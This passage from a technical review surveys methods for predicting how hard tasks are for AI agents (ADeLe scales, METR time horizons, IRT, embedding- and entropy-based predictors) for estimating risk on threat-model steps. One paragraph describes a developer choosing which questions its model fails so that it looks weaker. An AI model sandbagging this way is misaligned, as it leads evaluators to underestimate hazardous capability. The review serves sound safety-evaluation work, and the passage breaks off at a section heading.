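Disagreements like this are likely because models have different strengths and weaknesses. Zhou and colleagues found that knowledge depends mostly on a model's size, while reasoning models do better at logic, quantitative reasoning and abstraction. A small reasoning model and a large older model could have the same θ, yet the large one would have a much better chance at a step that requires specialist knowledge. If the predictions for several models imply very different values of b, the analyst should keep them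 separate.

### What later work has added

Most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested date from 2023 and 2024. The newest were the December 2024 version of o1 and four small models derived from DeepSeek-R1, which came out in January 2025. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) have since published a journal version in *Nature* under the same title.

The original rule of thumb for the levels refers to samples of people, but the original researchers did not measure how many people could answer the questions. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tried to tie the levels to the world's population. They collected questions with known human success rates from school assessments such as PISA and from open tests of reasoning. They gave a language model each question, its success rate and a description of the people who took the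 test, and asked it what share of all living people would answer correctly.

They then calculated a question's level as −log_B(p), where p is that share and B is a base fitted separately for each scale. If one person in 1,000 would succeed, the level is 3 with a base of 10 and about 4.3 with a base of 5. So until someone has fitted the bases, the same level on two scales can represent quite different shares of people who would succeed.

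Romero and colleagues checked the method by extrapolating from subgroups of test-takers to the whole group, whose results they knew. They report low errors for the best versions of the prompt. The final extrapolation, to all of humanity, is unchecked because no one has tested a representative sample. A clearer link to human performance would make the levels easier to interpret, but it would not by itself improve predictions of which questions an AI system gets right.

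*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) has its own rubrics for 18 capabilities and makes a weaker assumption. Level 4 means high demand on every scale, but the paper does not assume that levels are equivalent across scales.

Other work uses the ratings for different purposes. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the scales to choose a small set of questions that can replace a larger benchmark. *Cognitive Demand Steering for Adaptive Meta-Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) has a model rate each problem on 16 very similar scales, then uses the four highest ratings to select advice on how to solve it.

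*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses ADeLe's rubrics to study propensities, which are traits that make a model more likely to behave in a certain way. Propensities matter for misuse because a model that can help with a step may still refuse. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by a co-author of the ADeLe paper, suggests that a future extension of the method to propensities could help test whether a model behaves as intended (alignment) and whether safeguards would contain it if it did not (control). He acknowledges that he is probably biased in the method's favour.

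Zhou and colleagues point out a further problem for safety uses. A developer could use the rubrics to choose which questions its model should get wrong, so that it convincingly resembles a weaker model. A predictor trained on those answers would underestimate the model's chance of completing a hazardous step.

### Do the scales run out at the top?

Benchmark scores stop distinguishing between models once most models score close to 100%, a problem called saturation. Zhou and colleagues claim that their scales do not saturate. The journal version's conclusion, quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*, also lists saturation among the problems that the method addresses.

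The claim is reasonable as a description of the scales. They have no upper limit, and researchers can add harder questions without much effect on the measured abilities of weaker models. But a scale can only distinguish between models at levels where the battery has questions, and the battery has few at the top levels.

The rubrics stop at 5+, so a question slightly above level 5 gets the same rating as one far beyond it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that they have very few high-quality questions at that level, and the best models still answer a fair share of those correctly. o1 answered 84% of the whole battery correctly. An ability estimate above 5 depends on extending the curve beyond the last data point. To bring the curve down, the researchers add an artificial point at level 20, where they assume that success is zero, and give it half the total weight. If a model answered everything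 correctly up to level 5, the data would fit any ability between 5 and 20.

The random forest has a worse problem with hard tasks because it cannot extend a trend beyond its training data. Its predictions are averages of outcomes in that data. If a model succeeded on 60% of the most demanding questions, the forest would predict about a 60% chance of success on a far more demanding step. It would therefore tend to overestimate the chance of success on the hardest threat-model tasks.

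The battery also covers few kinds of task. Every question is in text, and few require a model to take a series of actions and adapt to the results. The researchers left out tasks with long answers or several valid ones, then removed another 12% of the questions because two grading models did not clearly agree on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. Many threat-model tasks would not have passed these filters, even leaving aside those that require physical skill or getting past an active defender.

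Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales with a second rubric, from 5 to 10+, for questions that the first one rates 5+. This would separate very hard tasks from hard ones. But the predictor could not use the higher ratings until models had attempted enough questions at those levels and some models had failed.

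## How well does the time a person needs predict the difficulty for an AI?

The time a task takes a person has no upper limit, whereas a demand rubric has a top level. People have also completed many kinds of steps that no AI model has attempted, so an analyst may be able to look up how long the step she is assessing takes or ask someone who knows the work.

METR, an organisation that tests what AI models can do on their own, measures difficulty by this human baseline time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled professionals on most of a set of 170 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. They then gave the tasks to AI agents, usually eight times each, and recorded how often the agents succeeded. The shortest tasks, such as picking out a shell script from a list of file names, take people about a second, and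 the longest takes 30 hours.

### Log time in place of difficulty

Kwa and colleagues fit this formula to each agent's results:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and a is a slope that determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The logarithms are natural. When t equals h, p is 0.50, so the time horizon is how long a person needs for a task that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

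This is the Rasch formula with log h as the ability and log t as the difficulty, plus a slope for each agent. The main difference is that t comes from people, so a new task has a difficulty as soon as someone has timed it, even if no model has tried it. This removes the cold-start problem.

Suppose an agent has a time horizon of two hours and completes 80% of tasks that take 24 minutes. This would be fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that the task length a model completes 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than its horizon. The two figures imply a slope of 0.86. If the analyst's step takes a skilled person eight hours, log 2 − log 8 is −1.39. Multiplying by the slope gives log-odds of success of −1.19, or a probability of 0.23. For a step that takes 32 hours, the probability is 0.08. Each doubling of the time lowers this agent's log-odds of success by about 0.6.

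### Averages and single tasks

Kwa and colleagues report that the logarithm of the time a person needs explains about 80% of the variance in tasks' success rates, averaged over all the models. Averaging smooths out each model's strengths and weaknesses. The tasks also range from seconds to hours, and models from GPT-3.5 onwards completed at least 95% of those that take under a minute, so some of the close fit comes from separating very short tasks from long ones. An analyst is more likely to compare steps that all take hours or days.

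Human time predicts difficulty less well for single tasks. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks with the same human time vary widely in difficulty for models. In a small side experiment, they had models attempt real repairs to METR's own software. Three of the repairs each took the software's maintainers five minutes and outside contractors between 69 and 93 minutes. OpenAI's o1 averaged 0.88 and 0.85 out of 1 on two of them and zero on the third, which required only simple comments in ten files. The other two models also failed the third.

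The probability of 0.23 in the example is therefore an average over eight-hour tasks. The agent might have a 0.23 chance on every one of them, or it might always succeed on some and always fail on the rest. The fitted slope already reflects this scatter, because success would fall more steeply with time if time were a perfect measure of difficulty. The analyst therefore does not need to allow for it again, as long as her step is similar to the tasks in METR's suite.

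Some of the scatter comes from how messy the tasks are. Kwa and colleagues checked the longer tasks for 16 features that make real work messy, such as a changing environment or a limited resource that the agent can waste. With each extra feature, the success rate fell about 8 percentage points further below what the task's length predicted. They warn that this may overstate the effect, because they chose the features partly for their apparent relevance to model performance. Messiness explained only a quarter of the variance that remained after accounting for time.

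### What METR's revisions changed

The analyst also needs the agent's horizon, h, and METR's estimates of it have changed. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks, rewrote or re-timed some of the old ones, and changed the software that runs the tests (METR, 2026). The estimated horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes. METR attributes these changes mainly to the new set of tasks and to random variation between runs. With a slope of 0.86, the new estimates would lower every prediction for GPT-4 by 0.7 logits and raise every prediction for GPT-5 by 0.4.

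In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. A penalty on steep slopes had made all the curves slightly too flat, and removing it cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR also tested how other choices affected the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was then the longest, at about 12 hours. Leaving out the tasks METR had made public reduced it to just over seven hours. Most of that drop came from a few machine-learning tasks, all from a benchmark whose tasks Kwa and colleagues rated at eight hours each. Opus 4.6 succeeded at least 86% of the time on each of four of these tasks, while its predecessor's success rates on them ranged from 0 to 50%.

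Failures on easy tasks also affect the predictions for hard ones. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 never failed a task that takes a person under 15 minutes, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, although the change made the model look more reliable. A few failures on very easy tasks flatten the curve that relates success to task length, which raises the predicted chance of success on long tasks.

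METR compared how well several curve shapes predicted results on held-out families of similar tasks. A logistic curve with the same slope for every agent did best, but the ordinary logistic curve and a Weibull curve, a shape common in survival studies, were close behind. The choice between the last two greatly affects a risk estimate. If both pass through the same two points for the agent in the example, its chance of success on an eight-hour task is 0.23 on the logistic curve and 0.16 on the Weibull curve. On a 32-hour task, the chances are 0.08 and 0.008. No task in METR's suite takes more than 30 hours, so we can't tell from the data which curve is right for longer ones.

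### Does fitted difficulty rise with log time?

Kwa and colleagues chose log time as their measure of difficulty. Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, tested how well it matches the difficulty that IRT infers from models' results. They fitted an IRT model, with a slope for each task, to results from five benchmarks, without using any human times. They compared the fitted difficulties of METR's 170 tasks with the human times. A straight line explained 81% of the variance in log time, and on that line, a task one unit more difficult took people 2.26 times as long.

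Liu and colleagues used this line to predict human times on other benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified, where annotators had sorted the tasks into four time ranges, the predictions rose from each range to the next. On Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, 92.3% of the predictions were between half and twice the recorded time, but they explained only 45% of the variance. If the times varied widely, predictions that accurate should explain much more of the variance in log time, so perhaps the times were mostly similar, or a few long tasks dominated the calculation. Liu and colleagues had left out the Cybench tasks that no model solved, because their fitted difficulties would be unreliable.

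These benchmarks were new only in that Liu and colleagues had not used the benchmarks' human times to fit the line. Models had attempted the tasks, and the IRT fit included the results. The method also predicts human time from difficulty, which is the reverse of the prediction the analyst wants to make.

With 81% of the variance explained, the line that best predicts difficulty from time adds 0.69 units of difficulty for each doubling of the time. Reading the original line backwards would add 0.85 units, which is too much because some tasks take people a long time for reasons that have little to do with their difficulty for models. To convert these units into logits, the analyst would also need the task's slope. Liu and colleagues give slopes of 3.92 for METR's tasks and 1.10 for GDPval, a benchmark of professional work from 44 occupations. The same increase in difficulty would therefore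 lower a model's log-odds of success more than three times as much on METR's tasks as on GDPval's, and she does not know which benchmark's tasks her step resembles.

Krsteski and Meyer found a weaker link on a larger and more varied collection of 1,676 tasks. When they predicted human time from fitted difficulty, the rank correlation was 0.42 and the average error was 0.857 in log minutes. They do not state the base of the logarithm, but it is probably natural, since they measure another quantity in nats, which are natural-log units. If so, the typical prediction was off by a factor of about 2.4. In base 10, the factor would be 7.2. The average error was almost the same on held-out benchmarks, at 0.863, but the rank correlation varied widely between benchmarks.

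The two studies may disagree less than their headline figures suggest. METR's times run from about one second to 30 hours. If they were spread evenly over that range on a log scale, a line that explained 81% of the variance would still leave errors with a standard deviation of about a factor of 4. For Krsteski and Meyer's predictions, the factor is about 3, if the logarithm is natural and the errors follow a bell curve. Errors of the same size produce a lower correlation when most tasks take a similar time than when tasks range from seconds to days. The size of the error is therefore more useful than the correlation to an analyst assessing a single step.

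### Measured times and estimated times

METR often has to estimate how long a task takes a person. Of the 31 tasks in its January suite that take eight hours or more, only five have measured times. For the rest, either nobody was timed or nobody who was timed succeeded, so a researcher estimated the time, sometimes with an expert's help. An analyst assessing a long, hazardous step would usually have to estimate the time too.

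METR compared measured times with estimates made beforehand for some tasks, and concluded that 80% of estimates are within a factor of 4 of the true time. A single timed attempt is only a little better, with 80% within a factor of about 3. If the errors of separate attempts are independent, the average of four attempts would be within a factor of about 1.6 of the true time in 80% of cases.

An estimate of eight hours therefore leaves a wide range of possible success rates. If the estimate is within a factor of 4 of the true time, the task takes between two and 32 hours, and the two-hour agent's chance of success is between 0.50 and 0.08. One estimate in five would be off by more than a factor of 4.

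The comparison also leaves out the tasks nobody completed, which are probably harder to estimate. Kwa and colleagues point out a related problem, which is that measured times include only successful attempts. Often fewer than half of the attempts at longer tasks succeed, and counting only successes tends to make those tasks look shorter than they are.

Errors in the estimates have the opposite effect at the top of the range. A task is more likely to be among the longest in the suite if someone has overestimated its time, so METR thinks the times for most of its longest tasks are probably overestimates. Correcting for this might reduce the horizon of Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, but METR has little confidence in the size of the correction.

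Estimates can also be wrong because the estimator imagines a different worker from the one who does the task. The annotators of SWE-bench Verified imagined an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues gave contractors four tasks that the annotators had expected to take less than 15 minutes each, and the contractors took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. Two tasks that the annotators had expected to take one to four hours took between two and three hours.

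In the experiment with METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. The models did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise cautions that its times probably exceed those of professionals who do equivalent work in their daily jobs and know the context. If the analyst asks a specialist how long a familiar step takes, the answer will probably be too short for METR's formula. A better question is how long the step would take a skilled person who had never worked on that system.

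### Asking a language model for the time

Liu and colleagues also asked two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to estimate from task descriptions how long each task would take a person. On SWE-bench Verified, the estimates were too close together to distinguish the longer tasks well. On Cybench, the models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently overestimated the times. Predictions based on fitted difficulty were more accurate on both benchmarks, but they depend on results that an untried task doesn't have.

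*WeirdML Time Horizons* calculates horizons from human times that a language model estimated, and reports that a single curve fits the data remarkably well. The curve could fit even if the estimates are wrong about people, because the language model may give longer times to tasks that look hard for AI. An analyst could still use such estimates to predict AI success if she used the same estimator for her step. She could not combine them with METR's horizons, partly because the WeirdML estimates assume a median AI researcher without AI assistance, while METR timed experienced contractors and let them use AI on some tasks.

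*AgentTime* (October 2026) compared two recent models' estimates of how long tasks would take them and how long the same tasks would take a skilled professional. Fable's estimates for the professional were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed the estimates by only 3%, but they could still be consistently too high or too low. The models sometimes named the person who had first completed the task, which suggests that some of their estimates draw on a remembered case, but there may be no similar case to draw on for an unusual step.

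### First-solve times in cybersecurity

Cybersecurity has its own source of measured times in capture-the-flag contests, where teams compete to solve security puzzles. Each puzzle hides a piece of text, the flag, that proves a team has solved it. Cybench takes its tasks from four such contests and records each task's first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team took. These times range from under five minutes to over 24 hours. They are appealing because skilled people produced them under real competition, and some published risk models use them to rank tasks.

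But the fastest time is shorter than a typical time, especially when many teams take part. If teams' times vary as much as METR found among its contractors, the fastest of 10 equally skilled teams would take about a third of the typical time, and the fastest of 100 about a seventh. Two equally difficult puzzles could therefore have quite different first-solve times just because one contest was larger. Liu and colleagues asked language models how long an expert would take on Cybench tasks but compared the answers with the fastest team's time, which may partly explain why the models' estimates were too long.

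Putting a first-solve time straight into METR's formula treats the fastest team's time as a typical contractor's. If a typical contractor would take seven times as long, correcting for this would lower the predicted success of the agent in the earlier example by 1.7 logits. However, the times that Liu and colleagues predicted for Cybench from METR's scale were mostly close to the first-solve times without any such correction. This suggests that the puzzles were about as hard for models as METR tasks that take a contractor as long as the fastest team took. If most people would need much longer than that team, the puzzles are easier for models than most people's times would imply.

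Kwa and colleagues expect time horizons to differ between fields, and their task suite mixes cybersecurity with software engineering and machine learning. A horizon fitted only to cybersecurity tasks would therefore be a better guide for a cyber step, as long as the analyst timed the step in the same way as those tasks were timed.

Even a perfectly measured time can be a poor predictor of difficulty for an AI if the work is tedious. Searching 200 log files at three minutes each takes a person ten hours, although no single file is hard. An agent that can write a short program to search them might finish in minutes. But tedious work is hard for an agent when small errors accumulate and it has no way to catch them. If it has to judge each file separately, with a 99% chance of getting each one right, its chance of making no mistakes is 13%.

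Contractors also spend time on things that a model can do almost instantly. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, reading the instructions and working out how to submit an answer often took between a quarter and three-quarters of the time. Across the recordings, contractors spent over a quarter of their time looking up things they had forgotten, such as how to forward a network port. By contrast, two of the hardest tasks for models, relative to their length, involved working out a hidden function while testing as few guesses as possible. An analyst would learn more about a step's difficulty for an AI from the separate times for reading, routine work and problem-solving than from the total.

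## Can difficulty be read from a task's text and materials?

If nobody has timed a step, an analyst can still try to predict its difficulty from its description and perhaps some of the materials a person would work with. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* points out that this assumes a task's text contains enough information about its difficulty. Tests on AI agents suggest that the text contains some, but that predictions get much worse on a new benchmark.

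### Turning a task into numbers

McCarthy and colleagues and Truong and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar embeddings. Ge and colleagues gave an open model a task statement, the reference solution and a question about how difficult the task would be for a coding agent. They took the embedding from the model's last layer at the final word and ignored the model's answer. The choice of model mattered little, since the 17 models they had tried on SWE-bench Verified all gave AUCs between 0.79 and 0.82.

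A language model can also rate the task, as in ADeLe. Ge and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 score each task on several scales, most of them from 1 to 5. One scale covers specialised knowledge, from basic Python to obscure protocols. Others cover how unusual the task is, how hard it is to find the cause of a bug and how hard it is to check the repair. An agent running GPT-5.4 explored the files to rate the surrounding code, with instructions not to solve the task. Ge and colleagues kept 15 of the 28 ratings: ten on the problem statement, three on the code, one on the tests and one on the reference solution.

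Token entropy measures how unsure a language model is about the next token, which is a word or part of one. If the model gives each possible token v a probability p(v), the entropy at that position is:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

Krsteski and Meyer had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write out its reasoning about each task, up to 4,000 tokens, without carrying out the task. They then ran the task and the reasoning through a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and recorded the entropy of its next-token predictions at every token of the reasoning. Their predictor uses summaries of these values, such as the average. Entropy is higher when probability is spread more evenly across the possible tokens. With natural logarithms, four equally likely tokens give an entropy of 1.39, while one token with a probability of 0.97 and three with 0.01 each give 0.17.

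There is some reason to expect a link with difficulty. *LoopCD* (2026) reports that on school arithmetic problems, wrong chains of reasoning generally had higher entropy than correct ones. But that study measured models on their own reasoning, while Krsteski and Meyer measure how a small model responds to a larger model's reasoning. Truong and colleagues suggest that a question is hard for a language model when the model's training data contained little similar text. If so, hard tasks might also contain less predictable text, though Truong and colleagues left their idea untested.

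Researchers disagree about whether high-entropy tokens mark real choices in the reasoning or only the model's uncertainty, according to *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). In *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a model's entropy was mostly close to 0 when it wrote numbers in a mathematical solution, but a separate measure of perceived difficulty rose at those points.

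Another drawback of entropy is that measuring it for a hazardous step requires a capable model to reason about how to do the step, which comes close to the trial the analyst is trying to avoid.

### Four coding benchmarks

Ge and colleagues tested embeddings and ratings on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks in a computer's command line) and GSO (making programs run faster). An embedding can contain thousands of numbers, while a benchmark may have only a few hundred tasks. An ordinary regression could fit those tasks perfectly and still predict new ones badly. Ge and colleagues therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights that minimise this quantity:

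sum of (fitted difficulty − predicted difficulty)² + λ × sum of (weights)²

The penalty, λ, keeps the weights small unless the data strongly support larger ones. Ge and colleagues chose its value by testing several on the training tasks, and used separate penalties for embeddings and ratings. They also tried fitting the weights and abilities together, which gave similar results.

The table shows the AUC on held-out tasks.

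| Predictor | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's average success rate | 0.718 | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.732 |
| Embeddings | 0.824 | 0.752 | 0.756 | 0.767 |
| Ratings | 0.840 | 0.743 | 0.778 | 0.794 |
| Embeddings and ratings | 0.841 | 0.763 | 0.787 | 0.792 |
| IRT fitted to all results | 0.945 | 0.918 | 0.916 | 0.932 |

The top row is the baseline, which ignores differences between tasks. The bottom row is a ceiling because its fit includes the results hidden from the other predictors. Embeddings and ratings together close 54% of the gap between baseline and ceiling on SWE-bench Verified, but only 30% on Terminal-Bench. Adding embeddings to the ratings raises the AUC by at most 0.02.

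On held-out benchmarks, the ratings predicted difficulty best without embeddings. A regression trained on ratings from the other three benchmarks had an AUC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with baselines of 0.571 and 0.637. Adding embeddings lowered these scores to 0.674 and 0.719, probably because an embedding also reflects a text's subject and style, so the regression picks up patterns that hold only in the training benchmarks. A rating of 4 for specialised knowledge should mean roughly the same in any benchmark. Zhou and colleagues similarly found that ADeLe's ratings lost much less accuracy on hidden benchmarks than word representations did.

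An analyst would probably get worse results than these. SWE-bench Pro has much the same format as SWE-bench Verified, which was in the training data. Ge and colleagues picked the 15 ratings by hand because they were useful across benchmarks, and reworded several scales to suit GSO and Terminal-Bench. The GSO result is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratings' gain over the baseline runs from 0.04 to 0.17.

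The AUC also does not show whether the predictor correctly predicted how hard GSO is overall. On a scale fitted to all four benchmarks, leaving out tasks that no agent solved, the average GSO task is 2.5 logits harder than the average SWE-bench Pro task and 3.8 logits harder than the average SWE-bench Verified task. An analyst moving to a new kind of task could face a jump in difficulty of this size.

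She may also have to predict ability, if nobody has tested the attacker's model with the attacker's scaffold. Ge and colleagues predicted the abilities of 30 held-out combinations on SWE-bench Verified by adding the separately fitted abilities of the model and the scaffold. The average error was 0.79 logits, about the same as when estimating ability by running the agent on ten randomly chosen tasks. An error that size would turn a true success probability of 0.12 into 0.23 or 0.06. The method cannot cover a scaffold that nobody has tested, and 46 of the 72 scaffolds in the data appear only once, which makes their fitted abilities unreliable.

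### When only the problem statement is available

Claude Opus 4.6 saw the reference solution and the tests when it rated the tasks, but an analyst seldom has either. A reference solution to a hazardous step would be instructions for carrying it out, and nobody should write those just to make a forecast.

Ge and colleagues repeated the experiment with ratings based on fewer materials. Each row of the table adds one kind of material to those above it.

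| Materials behind the ratings | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro | GSO | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problem statement | 0.786 | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.789 |
| Surrounding code and files | 0.797 | 0.735 | 0.713 | 0.796 |
| Tests | 0.833 | 0.748 | 0.728 | 0.797 |
| Reference solution | 0.845 | 0.750 | 0.774 | 0.799 |

With only the problem statement, the gain over the baseline shrinks by about half on SWE-bench Verified and by a third on SWE-bench Pro. On GSO it disappears, with a score of 0.710, slightly below the baseline's 0.718. Without its benchmark script, a GSO task is little more than the name of a function to speed up. A one-line summary of a threat-model task would be similarly uninformative. The analyst could probably improve the prediction by describing the starting conditions, target and success criteria.

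Accuracy on Terminal-Bench barely falls, perhaps because its instructions describe the desired outcome more fully. But the rating prompt for Terminal-Bench also included the designers' label of easy, medium or hard, which Ge and colleagues left in because a benchmark designer would normally know roughly how hard a task is. So some of the accuracy may come from human judgement.

The result can also depend on which model does the rating. When Ge and colleagues replaced Opus 4.6 with GPT-5.4, the AUC of the combined predictor changed by less than 0.02 on three benchmarks but fell from 0.80 to 0.70 on GSO, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 0.75. They chose Opus 4.6 because it did reasonably well on all four benchmarks. An analyst without results for her kind of task can't compare models this way.

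### Seventeen benchmarks

Krsteski and Meyer used a more varied collection of 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, which 497 agents had attempted. The tasks include coding, mathematics, web navigation, office work and cybersecurity. Their ridge regression predicts a task's position within its benchmark without using ratings by a language model.

The table gives the rank correlation between predicted and fitted difficulty.

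| Features | Held-out tasks | Held-out benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the description | 0.086 | 0.101 |
| Embedding of the reasoning | 0.107 | 0.017 |
| Entropy from one small model | 0.193 | 0.137 |
| All features | 0.399 | 0.225 |

On held-out benchmarks, entropy does only slightly better than the length of the description, and the embedding is almost useless. The full set of features does best in both tests. It combines entropy from five small models, measures of how much those models disagree, the embedding, the structure of the description and information about the benchmark. Using more models improved predictions on held-out tasks but did not consistently help on held-out benchmarks. Krsteski and Meyer suggest that the models may all respond to the same quirks of a benchmark's phrasing and format. On held-out tasks, adding the spread of entropy and its rise and fall during the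 reasoning worked better than using average entropy alone.

Embeddings did much better in Ge and colleagues' study than in Krsteski and Meyer's, possibly for several reasons. Ge and colleagues embedded the task with its solution, using a large model and a prompt about difficulty. Krsteski and Meyer embedded Claude's reasoning, using a much smaller model, and they acknowledge that a stronger model might change the result. The scores are also not comparable because, as Krsteski and Meyer stress, information about the agents also raises AUC.

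In their appendix, Krsteski and Meyer report somewhat different scores for the full set of features. They divide the tasks into ten groups instead of 50 and hide one group at a time. Ridge regression reaches 0.454 on held-out tasks and 0.277 on held-out benchmarks. The number of groups can't explain the change from 0.225 to 0.277 on held-out benchmarks, since that test hides one benchmark at a time in either case. Ordinary linear regression scores 0.451 and 0.295, and a random forest scores 0.475 and 0.130. The random forest is the best of the three on held-out tasks and the worst on held-out benchmarks, although in ADeLe random forests beat weighted sums on hidden benchmarks. An analyst therefore can't assume that the method that scores best on tasks from familiar benchmarks will also be best on hers.

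The correlation also varies widely between benchmarks. For ridge regression, its standard deviation across benchmarks is 0.26, almost as large as the average, so the correlation is probably close to zero or negative for some benchmarks. Given two tasks from a new benchmark, the linear regression identifies the harder one 60% of the time on average, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

We can learn little about security tasks from these averages. The data come from an early version of the collection that *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) describes. The full collection has 11,891 tasks from 30 benchmarks, but just 15 of those tasks, with results from eight agents, come from Cybench, the only benchmark devoted to cybersecurity. With so few tasks, chance alone would typically shift a correlation by about 0.27.

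The method's main advantage is that it uses fewer tokens than running the tasks. Krsteski and Meyer estimate that calculating the features for 100 tasks takes about 4 million tokens, while running each task ten times would take about 100 million.

### Tasks that are harder or easier than they look

Krsteski and Meyer also propose using prediction errors to find faulty tasks. Once agents have attempted a task, they subtract its predicted difficulty from its actual difficulty, both measured in standard deviations within the benchmark. A task that is much harder than predicted may be broken, and one that is much easier may have been in the agents' training data.

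They give two examples from SWE-bench Verified, both from an audit by OpenAI. The instructions for one task left out information that agents needed. Only 9% of attempts succeeded, and the task was 1.41 standard deviations harder than predicted. OpenAI had discussed the other task as a case of contamination, meaning that models had probably seen it in training. On that task, 72% of attempts succeeded, and it was 0.56 standard deviations easier than predicted.

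Both errors are in the expected direction, but two examples are weak evidence. The predictor gave both tasks a value of 0.05, almost exactly the benchmark average. The errors are therefore nearly identical to the observed difficulties, and a simple list of unusually hard and unusually easy tasks would have included the same two.

The analyst cannot calculate such an error for a step that no agent has attempted, but the causes that Krsteski and Meyer look for could still affect it. The step might depend on a detail that no public source explains, or a model might have memorised a detailed account of something very similar. A short description of the step may not reveal either.

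A strict scoring rule can make a task harder without changing its description. One set of legal tasks in *Messier* has about 60 checks per task, and an agent succeeds only if it passes every one. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each check would succeed on about 5% of the tasks. Krsteski and colleagues confirm that under this kind of rule, success can be close to zero even when agents pass many of the checks. An attacker may need to get much less right, or may need to get everything right on the first attempt. The analyst has to decide which applies before using a difficulty estimate learned from benchmark scores.

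### Letting difficulty vary between models

Ge and colleagues and Krsteski and Meyer give each task a single difficulty for all agents. Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, let it vary with each model's strengths. In their contextual multidimensional IRT model, the probability of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + u1·q1 + u2·q2 + ... + ur·qr)))

Here α is a language model's general level on one kind of question, u1 to ur are its abilities on r dimensions, and q1 to qr describe the question on the same dimensions.

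Suppose two models have an α of 0, one with abilities of (2, 0) and the other with abilities of (0, 2). On a question with values of (−1, 0.5), the sum is −2 for the first model and 1 for the second, so their chances of success are 0.12 and 0.73. On a question with values of (0.5, −1), the chances are reversed. The Rasch model cannot represent this reversal, because it gives the model with the higher θ the better chance on every question.

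Shang and colleagues first estimate α, the u values and the q values from recorded answers. They then train a small neural network to predict the q values from a question's embedding, so that they can place a new question with no recorded answers on the same dimensions. They kept 11 sets of questions with complete text from Truong and colleagues' data. They trained the method on one set at a time and tested it on held-out questions from that set and on questions from each of the others.

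One AUC measured how well the method ranked the language models on each question. The other measured how well it ranked the questions for each language model, which is closer to what the analyst needs to know about one attacker's model. When the training and test questions came from the same set, both scores were high. When they came from different sets, the method often still ranked the models fairly well, but its ranking of the questions was much closer to chance.

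Even these scores overstate how well the method usually does, because Shang and colleagues summarise each group of AUCs by its 90th percentile. Nine-tenths of the questions or models therefore score no higher than the reported figure. If that figure is near 0.5, the method ranks the questions little better than chance, or worse, for most models. But training on a single set of questions is a severe test, and more varied training data might help.

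Within a set, the extra dimensions consistently improved the ranking of models over the Rasch version by Truong and colleagues, which is unsurprising because the Rasch version ranks the models in the same order on every question. For the ranking of questions, Shang and colleagues claim only that their method is competitive on most sets. The extra dimensions have so far not solved the analyst's problem of moving to a new kind of task.

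### Predicting the overall level from a description

In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's score on a whole benchmark can be predicted from a description alone. They collected 2,290 scores that GPT-4 and GPT-4o had achieved in published papers. Other language models then predicted each score from a description of the benchmark and the test conditions, without the benchmark's name or any results.

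GPT-5's predictions were off by about 15 points out of 100 on average, while always guessing the average score would have been off by 21 to 23. GPT-5 did about as well on papers published in 2025, after its training data ended, so its accuracy probably didn't come only from memorized results. Seven PhD students made 140 predictions with an average error of 19.6 points, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average. Park and colleagues also asked GPT-5 which of two parts of the same benchmark would produce the higher score, and it answered this more reliably than it predicted the scores themselves.

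A 15-point error matters more when the true score is near zero than when it is near 50%. Predicting 50% when the true score is 65% is an error of about 0.6 logits, but predicting 20% when the true score is 5% is an error of about 1.6 logits, and the predicted chance of success is four times the true one. The descriptions also came from papers whose writers had usually seen the results and may have described hard benchmarks in ways that hinted at their difficulty. An analyst describing a step that no model has attempted has no results to draw on.

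## How much do the published accuracy figures say about one task?

To turn a predicted difficulty into a probability, an analyst needs to know how many logits the prediction is likely to be off. The studies of AI agents mostly report AUCs and rank correlations instead. An AUC can be high even when the predictor has no information about which tasks are hard. The analyst can convert a rank correlation into a rough error in logits, but that estimate leaves out any error shared by all tasks of a new kind.

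### How differences between agents raise the AUC

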